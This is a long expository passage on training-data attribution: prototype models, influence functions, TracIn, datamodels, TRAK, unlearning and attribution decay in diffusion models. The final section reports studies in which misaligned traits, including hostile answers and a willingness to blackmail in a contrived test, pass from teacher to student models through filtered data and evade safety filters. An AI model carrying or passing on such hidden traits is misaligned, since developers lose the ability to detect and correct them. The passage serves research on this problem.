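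In another test, researchers painted over a region with the average colour, and ProtoPNet still credited that region with about 84% of its original evidence. So although the arithmetic in the explanation is correct, "this head looks like that head" is a misleading description of it. The original ProtoPNet used convolutional networks, which also mix information between patches, but these figures don't show how much mixing occurs in them.

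Tomczyk and colleagues then built a model that encodes each part separately and compares parts and pairs of parts with learned prototypes. It was 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points less accurate on birds, aircraft and cars than the same model without the restriction, but its explanations predicted the effect of removing a part much better than ProtoPNet's did. The rank correlation between a part's claimed contribution and the actual effect was 0.94, against 0.17 for ProtoPNet, where 1 means the order is always the same. However, the program that crops the photo and divides it into parts still uses the whole photo. When that program ran again after each removal in a related test, the correlation fell from 0.93 to 0.62.

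Nearest neighbours on a network's representation have a similar gap. The retrieved examples determine the answer, but as with post-hoc examples, the display doesn't show why the network placed them close to the input. Su and colleagues' removal test has the same limit. They removed some training examples without changing the representation, which the network had learned from all of them, so the test measures an example's effect on the vote but not on the representation.

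### Studies with users

Kim and colleagues tested two prototype models, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, and two methods that highlight regions of a photo, with nearly 1,000 participants in all. ProtoTree checks a photo for one prototype after another and chooses a branch based on whether each is present. For the prototype models, the task was to identify bird species, which most people can't do unaided. The researchers also hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

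In one task, participants saw an explanation for a prediction and rated their confidence that the prediction was correct. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible answers and had to pick the correct one. They were right only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. These figures aren't specific to the prototype models. For the prototype models, participants also rated how similar the matched patches were, and their ratings differed from the models' scores, which supports Hoffmann's objection with human data.

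The study also shows how hard it is to present a faithful explanation in full. A single ProtoPNet explanation consists of ten prototypes with their source photos, heatmaps, scores and weights, so Kim and colleagues showed little more than the matching patches. ProtoTree had 511 decision points, which overwhelmed people in pilot tests, so participants in the final study worked through only the last two. The results therefore apply to simplified versions of the explanations. Participants liked having explanations and said they would switch to a model without them only if it were more accurate by 6.2% to 10.9%.

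Das and colleagues tested ProtoTEx with online workers on 20 sentences, half of which the model had misclassified, and collected 540 responses across two tasks. One task tested how well participants understood the model. They saw a sentence with five training sentences and had to predict the model's answer. They were right 50% of the time with ProtoTEx's examples and 43.3% with random ones. Das and colleagues calculated that random guessing would be right 40% of the time, because two of the five options meant "propaganda", two meant "not propaganda" and one meant "no idea".

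That advantage seems to come from people answering more often. With random examples, 23.3% of responses were "no idea", compared with about 8% with ProtoTEx's examples. Among those who made a prediction, about 56% were right with random examples and 54% with ProtoTEx's. The prototypes made people more willing to guess but apparently no more accurate. Participants also saw examples chosen for the sentence in question, so the study doesn't show that they could predict the model's output on new sentences.

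In the other task, participants judged whether the sentence contained propaganda. They were right 59% of the time with no help and 44% with random examples. Das and colleagues then grouped the responses to simulate models of different accuracy. People who saw both the model's prediction and its examples were right 84% of the time when the model was always right and 26% when it was always wrong. They largely followed the model, even though the researchers had told them it was wrong half the time.

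Tomczyk and colleagues ran a pilot study in which 33 people each used four kinds of explanation for bird photos. Participants chose among explanations for four possible species, and the paper measures simulatability by how often their choice matched the model's prediction. The rate was 51.5% for the new part-based model, 46.5% for an earlier prototype model called ProtoViT, 38.4% for the highlighting method Grad-CAM and 33.3% for another part-based model. With 99 trials per method, the new model led ProtoViT by five answers, and the paper reports no significance test for this measure.

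The instructions also asked people to pick the bird's true species, not to predict the model's answer. A match with the model's answer shows that people found the explanation for that answer the most convincing, which is weaker evidence of understanding than a deliberate prediction would be. When participants instead judged whether a single prediction was correct, they did best with Grad-CAM, scoring 64.6% averaged over right and wrong predictions. Scores were 53.4% with the new model and 54.7% with ProtoViT, and guessing would give 50%.

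## Examples chosen because they changed the model

Similarity compares examples inside a representation that the model learned from all its training data, so it can't show which examples shaped the model. The leave-one-out effect measures that directly. Let θ be the parameters after training on all n examples, θ₋ the parameters after retraining without example z, and L the loss. The effect of z on a test case t is then:

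effect = L(t, θ₋) − L(t, θ)

The influence of a training example z on a test example t is positive if z helped the model with t. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) estimated these effects from the trained model alone, instead of retraining it once per example. It used influence functions, which statisticians had developed in the 1970s and 1980s for much smaller models.

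### From a small change in weight to a formula

An influence function starts with a slight change in an example's weight. Training minimises the average loss R, in which each example has a weight of 1/n. Suppose we give z a small extra weight ε and let training reach the new minimum, θ′. The slope at a minimum is zero, so

∇R(θ′) + ε∇L(z, θ′) = 0

where ∇ stands for the gradient. At the old parameters, ∇R was zero too. Close to them it grows roughly in proportion to the distance moved, at a rate given by the Hessian H, the table of second derivatives of the average loss. We can therefore replace ∇R(θ′) with H(θ′ − θ) and solve for the change in the parameters:

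θ′ − θ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Removing z means taking away its weight of 1/n, so ε is −1/n. Multiplying by the gradient of the test loss turns the change in parameters into a change in loss:

effect ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(t, θ) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The last term, the gradient of the training loss, measures how strongly the example still pulls on the finished model's parameters. It is large for examples that the model fits badly, including outliers and examples with wrong labels. The inverse Hessian accounts for how tightly the whole training set constrains the parameters. The same pull moves them further in a direction where the average loss is nearly flat than in one where it rises steeply. The gradient of the test loss then picks out the parameter changes that affect this particular output, so the explanation is local.

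Including the inverse Hessian can change which examples count as helpful. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and explained its output for an image of a 7. Without the inverse Hessian, every 7 in the training set was rated helpful and every 1 harmful, because pixel values are never negative. With it, many of the 7s were rated harmful. In another of their experiments, some of the training images that most helped a network recognise a fish were photos of dogs.

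Influence can also reveal a problem that is hard to see in the model's parameters. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital, after removing 20 of the 24 young children from the data. Of the four children left, three had been readmitted. The model then misjudged many children in the test set. Its coefficient for being a child didn't stand out, since 14 of the 127 features had larger ones. But for a misjudged child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

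For a network with a million parameters, the Hessian has a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoided writing it out by using an iterative procedure to approximate H⁻¹∇L(t, θ) once for each test case. Computing each training example's influence then requires only that example's gradient and a dot product.

### A fit small enough to check by hand

Fitting the one-parameter model y = θx by least squares to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6) gives θ = 23/14, or about 1.643, which is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x². Without (3, 6), θ is 1 and the line passes exactly through the other two points.

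For the influence estimate, let the loss be half the squared error, whose gradient is −x(y − θx). The fitted line passes 1.07 below (3, 6), so the gradient there is −3.21. The Hessian is the average of x², or 14/3. The estimated change from removing the point is therefore 1/3 × 3/14 × (−3.21) = −0.23, which gives θ ≈ 1.413. At x = 2, the full model predicts 3.29, the refitted model predicts 2.00, and the influence estimate is 2.83. The estimated change has the right sign but is about a third the size of the real one.

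The error arises because the Hessian still includes the point we meant to remove. The squares are 1, 4 and 9, so (3, 6) supplies 9 of the 14 units of curvature that hold the line in place. Once it has gone, only 5 are left, and −3.21 divided by 5 is −0.643, exactly the true change. The estimate is much better for points that carry less of the fit:

| Point removed | Share of curvature | Prediction at x = 2 after refitting | Influence estimate |
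|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 7% | 3.38 | 3.38 |
| (2, 2) | 29% | 3.80 | 3.65 |
| (3, 6) | 64% | 2.00 | 2.83 |

A single training example among thousands seldom changes a model this much, but those that do are the ones an explanation should identify correctly.

An example can contribute to an output in more than one sense, even when the arithmetic is exact. The prediction at x = 2 is a weighted sum of the three labels, and (3, 6) supplies 2.57 of the 3.29, or 78%. Removing it lowers the prediction by only 39%, because the other points then get more weight. A display reading "contributed 78%" would therefore be correct, but most readers would misunderstand it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* uses this kind of exact sum to show that a single informative example can deserve credit for a whole prediction.

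### What the estimate means for a neural network

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reaches it. Simple models can meet both conditions. For a classifier of handwritten digits trained on 55,000 images, Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched actual retraining. For a small neural network that hadn't finished training, the correlation between estimated and actual changes was still 0.86 for the 100 most influential images. In that test, however, they continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps instead of starting from scratch.

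In 2021 Basu, Pope and Feizi reported that influence functions often fail to predict the result of retraining a neural network, and called the estimates "fragile" and "erroneous". The estimates' accuracy depended on the network's width and depth, the penalty on large parameters, the method for approximating the inverse Hessian, and the test case.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to five sources. A network that starts again from random parameters may settle in a different minimum from one that continues from the old parameters. Users of the method also add a small constant λ to the diagonal of the Hessian, which may otherwise have no inverse, and this acts as a penalty on moving far from the trained model. Training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, so retraining mixes the effect of removing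 an example with the effect of training for longer. The other two sources are errors in the ordinary sense: the formula approximates a curve by a straight line, and the inverse is inexact. For most of the networks that Bae and colleagues studied, these two were at least ten times smaller than the rest. (In the three-point fit, the straight line caused the whole error, but there each point was a third of the data.)

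Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different kind of change. Suppose we adjust the finished model to fit one example less well, while keeping its parameters and its outputs on the training data as close as possible to what they were. They call the result the proximal Bregman response function, and the influence estimates matched it well on a wide range of tasks. Part of this agreement follows from the mathematics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability research, derives the usual damped estimate as the exact rate at which the adjusted model starts to change as the example's weight is reduced. The experiments therefore mainly add evidence that the match still holds when the example's full weight is removed.

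Whether this makes influence functions useful as explanations depends on how users interpret the scores. Bae and colleagues say the adjusted question is good enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples, and they fairly point out that the effect of longer training doesn't belong in an explanation. But a user who reads the score as a causal claim will think it shows how the model would differ if it had never seen the example, and for neural networks the score is weak evidence of that.

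### Adding up an example's effects during training

Another way to avoid retraining is to follow the training run that actually took place. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, credit an example with the drop in test loss each time a training step uses it. If each step uses one example, these credits add up exactly to the total drop in test loss between the start and end of training. Their method, TracIn, approximates each drop by the step size times the dot product of two gradients. Since nobody saves the parameters at every step, the practical version uses a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

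score = sum over checkpoints of: step size × ∇L(t) · ∇L(z)

TracIn needs no Hessian, but its score can have the opposite sign to the leave-one-out effect. This happens with the three points from earlier and a test case at x = 2 whose true value is 2. If training starts at θ = 0, a step on (3, 6) raises θ towards 1 and so reduces the test loss. The product of the gradients is (−4) × (−18) = 72. At the end of training, when θ is 1.643, the same example pulls the line too high, and the product is 2.57 × (−3.21) = −8.3. Added over these two checkpoints with equal steps, the point counts as strongly helpful, because its score includes progress that the other two points would have made without it. Yet removing it and refitting would reduce the test loss to zero.

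Garima and colleagues see an advantage in TracIn when the data contain duplicates. Removing one of two identical examples may not change the model, even if the pair together influenced it. TracIn assigns influence to both.

In the main test of TracIn, 10% of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photos, were given a wrong label, and all the images were ranked by their influence on their own loss. TracIn found more than 80% of the mislabelled images in the first fifth of the ranking, and influence functions found less than half. Both methods used only the network's last layer, because the full Hessian would have taken too much computation. The choice of checkpoints also affected which images ranked highest. An early checkpoint put more mislabelled deer and frogs near the top, and a later one put more trucks there, probably because the network learned those classes at different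 times. Finding wrong labels is useful, but it doesn't test whether the scores predict how the model changes when its training data change.

### Learning the effects from many retrained models

With enough computing power, researchers can retrain a model on different subsets of its data and see how its outputs change. In *Datamodels* (2022), Ilyas, Park and colleagues trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images. Each network took about 17 seconds to train on one processor. For each photo whose classification they wanted to explain, they recorded every network's margin, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. They fitted a linear regression to predict the margin from a list of ones and zeros marking which training images a network had seen. Each training image's coefficient estimates its effect on the margin. The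 regression includes a penalty that drives most coefficients to zero, on the assumption that any one output depends on few training images.

The regression works surprisingly well, given how complicated training is. On subsets that Ilyas and colleagues had not used for fitting, the correlation between predicted and actual margins was above 0.99. They also found from the coefficients that for half of the test photos, removing fewer than 200 chosen training images would make the networks misclassify the photo.

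Datamodels describe a training procedure rather than a single model. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting points can give different outputs for the same photo, and the regression averages over such differences. That average is enough for a developer who wants to know how a dataset affects the models trained on it, but a person who receives a decision from one network learns only what networks trained the same way tend to do.

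*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) used the same idea to define the linear datamodeling score, a standard test for methods that need less computation. Researchers train models on many random subsets of the training data and record the models' outputs on one test case. They then predict each output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in that subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, averaged over test cases. It is 1 if the predicted order is always right and about 0 if the attribution scores are useless. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each half the size of the full training set, and trained five models per subset to average out chance.

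Because the test uses ranks, it ignores the size of the effects. In the three-point fit, the influence scores for the prediction at x = 2 are −0.09 for (1, 1), −0.37 for (2, 2) and 0.46 for (3, 6). The three pairs have sums of −0.46, 0.37 and 0.09, and refitting on those pairs gives predictions of 2.00, 3.80 and 3.38. The pairs rank in the same order by sum and by prediction, so the test gives the maximum score of 1, even though the estimated effect of (3, 6) was only about a third of its actual effect.

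Park and colleagues designed their own method, TRAK, to do well on this test with a fraction of the computation. It treats the trained network as a linear model whose input features for each example are the gradient of the network's output on that example. These gradients have as many entries as the network has parameters, so TRAK multiplies them by a random matrix that shortens them to at most a few thousand numbers while roughly preserving their dot products. It can then use a known influence formula for linear classifiers, in which the Hessian is now a small matrix. Finally, it averages the results over several networks trained on random subsets and sets the smallest scores to zero. The original formula also corrects for examples that strongly affect the fit, a correction missing from the worked example. Park and colleagues left this correction out of TRAK because it made little difference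 in their experiments.

On average, TRAK's scores were about as accurate as those from datamodels, with less than a hundredth of the computation, and clearly more accurate than those from influence functions, TracIn or similarity between representations. But users see only the examples at the top of the list, and these can be wrong even when the scores are accurate on average. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) tested how much the random shortening of gradients changes the ranking. TRAK correctly identified the most helpful example 68% of the time with gradients shortened to 1,350 numbers, 44% with 900 and 26% with 450.

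### Language models

A model with billions of parameters is too large to retrain thousands of times, and its Hessian is too large to invert directly. In 2023 Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to large language models using an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats each layer of the network separately and replaces the layer's share of the Hessian with two much smaller matrices, one for the numbers that enter the layer and one for the gradients that flow back to its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, EK-FAC stores about two million numbers instead of a trillion. This approximation assumes that the layer's inputs and gradients vary independently, and EK-FAC partly corrects the resulting error.

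ASTRA, published in 2025, is one of the more accurate successors. According to Barez and colleagues, it starts from EK-FAC, refines the result in steps, and gets closer to the true inverse with less tuning. This reduces the calculation error but not the gap between the adjusted model and a retrained one. Other work from 2025 accounts for the randomness of training by estimating how the data affect the whole range of outputs that different runs could produce. Barez and colleagues still list three unsolved problems for the largest models: approximation errors that build up over training, variation between runs, and memory and computing requirements.

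High scores have also proved a poor guide to which documents to delete. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to find the documents behind a small language model's toxic output. Dropping the top-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of all documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and stray unusual words in harmless text. When Coalson and colleagues scored individual words in context, subtracted what non-toxic prompts had in common with toxic ones, and penalised the flagged passages during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10.

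So the gradients contained the information, but whole documents were the wrong unit of analysis. A user shown the top-scoring documents would have seen many harmless ones, with no way to tell why they scored highly. Matlin and colleagues warn more generally that a pattern people can recognise in influential data may not be the reason the data mattered.

Reinforcement learning raises a further difficulty because the model generates its own training examples. For each prompt it produces several responses, called rollouts, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested attribution in this setting by planting a behaviour with a known cause. Early in training, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model received a bonus for answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Attribution methods had a real effect to detect, because in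 a closely matched earlier set-up, removing the rewarded rollouts and retraining had made the behaviour 15 to 35 percentage points less common, while removing the same number of random ones had made no difference.

About 40% of the rollouts that TracIn and a simplified TRAK ranked highest had earned the bonus, compared with 9% by chance. But ranking training steps by the length of their gradients, with no reference to the behaviour, did about as well. Under this training method, the model learns nothing from a group of responses that all earn the same reward, and the bonus created differences in reward. Long gradients therefore marked the steps in which the model had learned anything. Among those steps, every method was close to chance at finding rollouts that had earned the bonus.

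Nautiyal also scored individual responses newly generated from a saved copy of the model, and measured how often a method ranked a response with the behaviour above one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Adjusted for fluency, the results for three training runs were 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63, but the second run's result fell to 0.53 on a fresh set of responses from the same model. In all three runs, however, the gradient of the word "QZXBT" alone pointed in the expected direction, provided that the comparison used the word as it occurred in real responses. The experiment covers only one small model with one artificial trigger, but like the toxicity experiment, it suggests that scores for single words are more informative than scores for whole texts.

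### When the top of the list explains badly

The highest-scoring examples can be unhelpful even when the scores are correct. They may be the same outliers for every output, or near copies of one another. AIDE, described earlier, addresses both problems for classifiers.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, propose a way to score the chosen set as a whole. They mix the gradients of the selected examples, with weights that can't be negative and add up to 1, and check how closely the mixture reproduces the gradient of the output they want to explain. The result is in decibels:

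selection relevance = 10 × log₁₀(squared length of the target gradient ÷ squared error of the mixture)

At 0, the mixture is no closer to the target than a gradient of zero would be. At 20, its squared error is a hundredth of the target's squared length, and at −20 it is a hundred times the target's squared length.

Schoenegger and Roth also propose a new way to choose examples. It builds a set from the 100 highest-scoring examples by repeatedly adding the one that best combines high influence with coverage, which means that each of the 100 has something similar in the final set. A setting λ controls the balance, from influence alone at 0 to coverage alone at 1. They tested the method on three language models with up to about a billion parameters. They chose from 86,600 training texts, using two gradient-based methods (DataInf, which approximates influence functions, and LESS) and plain word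 overlap. Here are some results for sets of ten.

| How the ten examples were chosen | Selection relevance (dB) |
|---|---|
| DataInf, highest influence | −22.87 |
| DataInf, coverage alone (λ = 1) | −19.54 |
| Random | −2.57 |
| DataInf, lowest influence | −0.14 |
| Word overlap, highest | 22.24 |
| Word overlap balanced with coverage (λ = 0.5) | 30.00 |

Coverage improves on the plain top ten in both cases, but with DataInf it still does far worse than a random choice. Schoenegger and Roth interpret the good results of the least influential examples as a sign that these examples support the model's output without disturbing it. A simpler explanation is that the examples' gradients are close to zero, so their mixture is too, and a mixture of zero scores 0 by definition.

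The low scores at the top of the table may also be partly due to the rule that the weights add up to 1. Suppose the target gradient is (1, 0) and the only selected example has the gradient (10, 0). The two point in the same direction, but the rule gives the example a weight of 1, so the error is 9 and the score is −19. Long gradients therefore lower the score, and the most influential examples tend to have them.

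Schoenegger and Roth checked their measure, selection relevance, by training the models for one more step on each selected set and seeing whether the original output became more likely. Its correlation with the change in likelihood was only 0.09 across all the sets, but 0.58 among those that scored above 0. An improvement from −22.87 to −19.54 is therefore in the range where the measure predicts almost nothing, so the case for balancing influence with coverage depends on the word-overlap results. The selected examples are relevant to the output, but word overlap doesn't measure whether the model learned anything from them. The study also didn't involve users.

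Even with a short and varied list, people have to guess what the model learned from each example. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* computes which pixels of a training photo most affect its attribution score. When a training photo showed both a person and a dog, the method highlighted the person if the test photo was of a person, and the dog if it was of a dog. The attribution score is the cosine similarity between gradients, which Hanawa and colleagues recommend. It ignores the gradients' length, which partly determines how much an example changed the model.

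## What removing examples reveals about their effect

An influence score estimates what a model would do without an example. Researchers can test this more directly by comparing the model's outputs with those of a model that didn't learn from the example. To get that second model, they can retrain without the example, make a finished model unlearn it, or build the model from parts they can switch off.

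### Retraining and unlearning

Retraining a model without an example shows that example's effect clearly only if the random parts of training stay the same. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024) therefore started every run from the same parameters, kept the training order fixed and replaced the removed image with an all-black one. Testing 384 images this way required training 385 models.

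These were diffusion models, which generate a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. If two models start from the same noise, any difference between their pictures comes from the models.

Unlearning starts from the finished model and trains it further to do badly on one example, often while continuing to train it on the rest. Doing this for every training example is still expensive, so some methods work in reverse. They make the model unlearn the generated picture and then check which training images it now handles worse. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, score each training image by the relative rise in its loss, averaged over many samples of noise:

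score = (new loss − old loss) ÷ (new loss + old loss)

A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 scores 0.33, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 scores only 0.09. Serrà and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure doesn't establish that a training image caused the picture. They rely on earlier experiments in which unlearning in the two directions gave correlated results.

Unlearning may also leave the information in place. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the unlearning methods they tested on language models appeared to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. Those methods targeted a whole subject, not single examples, but a model that only hides what it learned from an example is still a poor substitute for one that was never trained on it.

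### A model built for removal

Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, design a model from which images can be removed without the computation of retraining or the uncertainty of unlearning. Their diffusion ensemble averages the predictions of separately trained diffusion models, called components, at every step. Each component trains on a different selection of the images. To remove an image, a program switches off every component trained on it and averages the predictions of the rest, which the image did not influence.

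Images must be assigned to components so that any one image can be removed without losing another. With four components and each image in exactly two, there are six possible pairs, so six images can each have their own. Removing the image assigned to components 1 and 2 means dropping both components, but each of the other five images is still in at least one of the remaining two. Most of the ensembles in the 2024 paper had 22 components. If each image goes into 11 of them, there are 705,432 combinations, so one ensemble can replace hundreds of thousands of retrained models.

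The removal is complete, but in both of these examples it also switches off half the model, so a changed picture may reflect the loss of components more than the loss of the image. An unchanged picture is stronger evidence, because it stayed the same despite both losses. This suits Dai and Gifford, who were looking for pictures that don't change, but it complicates comparisons between small and large training sets. Components trained on more data may agree more closely with each other, and then switching off half of them would change the picture less, whichever image was the target.

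In 2024, Dai and Gifford compared ablation, their term for switching components off, with retraining on the set of 384 images. For each of 1,024 generated pictures, they listed the eight training images that looked most similar and the eight whose removal changed the picture most. The two lists shared at least one image for 272 pictures with ablation and 283 with retraining, compared with about 159 expected by chance. By this rough measure, the two methods gave similar results. With both, the training images that looked most similar were usually not the ones whose removal changed the picture most.

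A faster approximation of ablation produced lists that overlapped with the similar images for 838 pictures. Anyone who judged the methods by how convincing their examples looked would have preferred the approximation to exact removal.

### Single examples matter less as data grow

The 2026 study measures how much any one removal can change a picture. The researchers remove each unit of training data in turn, generate the picture again from the same noise, and record the largest change:

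counterfactual radius = largest distance between the original picture and any picture generated with one unit removed

In 16 of the 24 ensembles, a unit was a single image. In six it was all the images of one person, and in two it was all the works of one artist. The training sets came from seven public collections and ranged from 256 to 162,770 images. Dai and Gifford generated 25 to 100 pictures from each ensemble.

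The average radius shrank as the training set grew, roughly following a power law, which the researchers call attribution decay. Training set size explained 85% of the variation in the radius when they compared pixels (on logarithmic scales) and 59% when they used a measure of similarity in content. In one example, an ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks produced a picture whose nearest training image was a 15th-century painting that may be by Robert Campin. Removing Campin's works changed the picture considerably. In another, an ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks produced a picture closest to a landscape by Thomas Jones, and removing all of Jones's works left it almost the same.

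To check that ablation, which switched off half the model, wasn't causing the decay, Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models on sets of 256 and 1,024 handwritten digits. Two models used a full set, and each of the others lacked one image. The radius was again smaller for the larger set, which addresses that concern, but only for training sets of up to 1,024 images.

The radius might also fall because one image is a smaller share of a larger set. To test this, the researchers divided the digits at random into 96 units, so that removing one unit took out about 1% of the data at every size. The radius still fell as the set grew from 256 to 8,192 images. It also fell in models that generate pictures from text prompts, and when the number of passes through the data stayed the same.

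Even a small radius allows slight changes, which are almost inevitable when pixel values are continuous. Dai and Gifford therefore trained an ensemble on digits whose pixels were either black or white. Of 3,731 generated pictures, 14 had a radius of exactly zero, meaning no single removal changed even one pixel.

The study also tests the common practice of crediting a picture to the most similar training image. If the model still produces a picture closest to that image after losing it, the credit was wrong. Removing half the model can itself change which image is closest. To correct for this, the researchers measure how often the closest image stays the same after they remove the credited image, and divide by how often it stays the same after they remove a random unit. If these rates were 60% and 80%, the estimated rate of false credit would be 75%. This rate rose with the size of the training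 set, so the most similar image became a poorer guide to what the model needed to produce the picture.

### When no single example is necessary

In MIT's article about the study, *When AI art has no author* (2026), Dai says that if removing each item in turn changes nothing, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one of them. This is a narrower claim than that no training example explains the picture. The article itself goes further than Dai, saying of large models that "the connection itself has disappeared".

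A small case shows why the broader conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a model labels a photo by a vote of the three training photos most similar to it. The five most similar show nearly identical cats, and all the rest show dogs.

| Cats removed | Three nearest examples | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | cat, cat, cat | cat |
| 3 | cat, cat, dog | cat |
| 4 | cat, dog, dog | dog |
| 5 | dog, dog, dog | dog |

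The model answers "cat" because of the cats, but removing any three of them leaves the answer unchanged, while removing any four flips it. Every cat therefore has a leave-one-out effect of zero, so removing examples one at a time cannot attribute the answer to any of them. Philosophers call this overdetermination, where no single cause is necessary because several would each be enough or because there are more than needed.

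Other removal tests do detect the cats' effect. Suppose we keep a random half of the data, as Ilyas and colleagues did for datamodels, so each cat has an even chance of staying. Keeping a given cat then changes the answer when exactly one of the other four remains, which happens in 4 of the 16 possible combinations. Its average effect on the chance of the answer "cat" is therefore 25 percentage points, although its leave-one-out effect in the full set is zero.

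Dai and Gifford conjecture that attribution decays because large training sets repeat the important features many times, so no single source is necessary, much as in the cat example. If so, their result shows that many examples share responsibility for a picture, not that the training data had no effect on it. They suggest that removing duplicates from a training set might make outputs easier to attribute, which would be a useful test of the conjecture.

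### Individuals, groups and the whole corpus

A group effect is the change from removing several examples together. It can be large even when every member's leave-one-out effect is zero, as with four of the cats. In the 2024 work, removing all the images of one kind of digit or clothing generally made the models generate that kind less often, whether the researchers used ablation or retraining. Ilyas and colleagues also found that removing a small, well-chosen group of images was often enough to change a classifier's answer.

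Which examples are removed matters more than how many. Serrà and colleagues retrained a diffusion model from scratch without a random 40% of its data, and from the same noise it generated pictures very similar to the original model's. Removing 40% at random leaves plenty of examples of anything common. Removing a much smaller group could have a larger effect if it included every example of something rare.

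So researchers have to choose which groups of examples to remove, because there are too many possible groups to try them all. Grouping by person or artist is natural for questions about credit, but attribution decay appeared in both cases. Dai and Gifford conclude that only coarser groupings could avoid it. *GUDA* estimates the effect of leaving out a whole artistic style or object category, using a short round of unlearning instead of retraining for each group. This takes less computation, but somebody still has to define the groups.

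The largest group of examples one could remove is the whole corpus. A diffusion model with no training data would produce only noise, so every picture depends on the corpus, but this dependence doesn't explain why the model produced one picture rather than another.

A general trend also may not hold for a particular picture. Dai and Gifford note that image models trained on about a billion images can still produce near copies of single training images, at a rate of around one in a million. One training image may well explain such a copy. The largest training set in their experiments had 162,770 images, so applying the result to commercial models means extrapolating by a factor of several thousand.

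It is an open question whether attribution decay occurs in language models. Dai and Gifford expect it to, because redundancy is a property of the data rather than of diffusion models. Decay is plausible for grammar or common knowledge, which millions of documents repeat, but less so for a fact that only one document states.

The measurement doesn't carry over easily to language models either. They write one word or part of a word at a time, so a tiny change in probability can lead to a different word and then to a different text. A document could seem important merely because removing it changed one early word. A better test would measure how much removing the document changes the probability of a fixed answer.

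### Effects that a reader can't see in the examples

Even when a removal test finds the right group of examples, reading them may not show why they affected the model. The clearest evidence comes from distillation, in which one language model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that wasn't a plain number sequence and trained a student on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction showed no comparable shift.

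Cloud and colleagues first described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They also showed it with a harmful trait, using a teacher that tended to give malicious answers. They had the teacher write number sequences, removed numbers with bad associations, and trained a student on the rest. About 10% of the student's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile in ways its developers wouldn't want, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. When the teacher wrote worked solutions to school mathematics problems instead, the rate was about 8%, even though the researchers kept only correct solutions that a language model judged harmless.

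The researchers looked for hidden references to the traits by reading the most frequent outputs, asking a language model to judge the data, and putting the examples in a model's prompt instead of training on them. None of these methods reliably found the traits. A person given one of the number sequences as the explanation for an answer about owls would learn nothing from it, even if the attribution were perfectly accurate.

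The effect seems to depend on similarity between the teacher and student models rather than on any meaning in the data. It generally disappeared when the researchers built the two from different base models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly began training from the same parameters.

A toy model with two parameters, p and q, shows how this can work. Suppose that p + q determines the numbers the model writes, that q alone determines how often it names owls, and that both start at 0. Raising the teacher's q to 1 changes its numbers to those for a sum of 1. When a student with the same starting point learns to imitate those numbers, gradient descent raises both of its parameters to 0.5. The student then names owls more often, although it has seen only numbers. If the student were built differently, so that its numbers depended on p − q, imitating the same teacher would lower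 its q to −0.5, and it would name owls less often.

Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the teacher has taken one small training step from the same starting point as the student, then a small step by the student towards the teacher's outputs, on any data, almost always moves it towards the teacher's trait as well. The theorem gives little indication of how large the effect is after ordinary training, which is disputed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common way to train a model further by adjusting a small number of added parameters. It also notes that OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trains the customised models that showed the effect most reliably. In Cloud and colleagues' tests, open models showed the effect less consistently, and preferences for some animals didn't transfer at all.

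Traits can also persist after filtering in more realistic training. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that had picked up traits from training on a teacher model's responses, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. They found that replacing the teacher's responses to certain small sets of prompts with another model's responses removed these two traits, but deleting those prompts from the training data did not.

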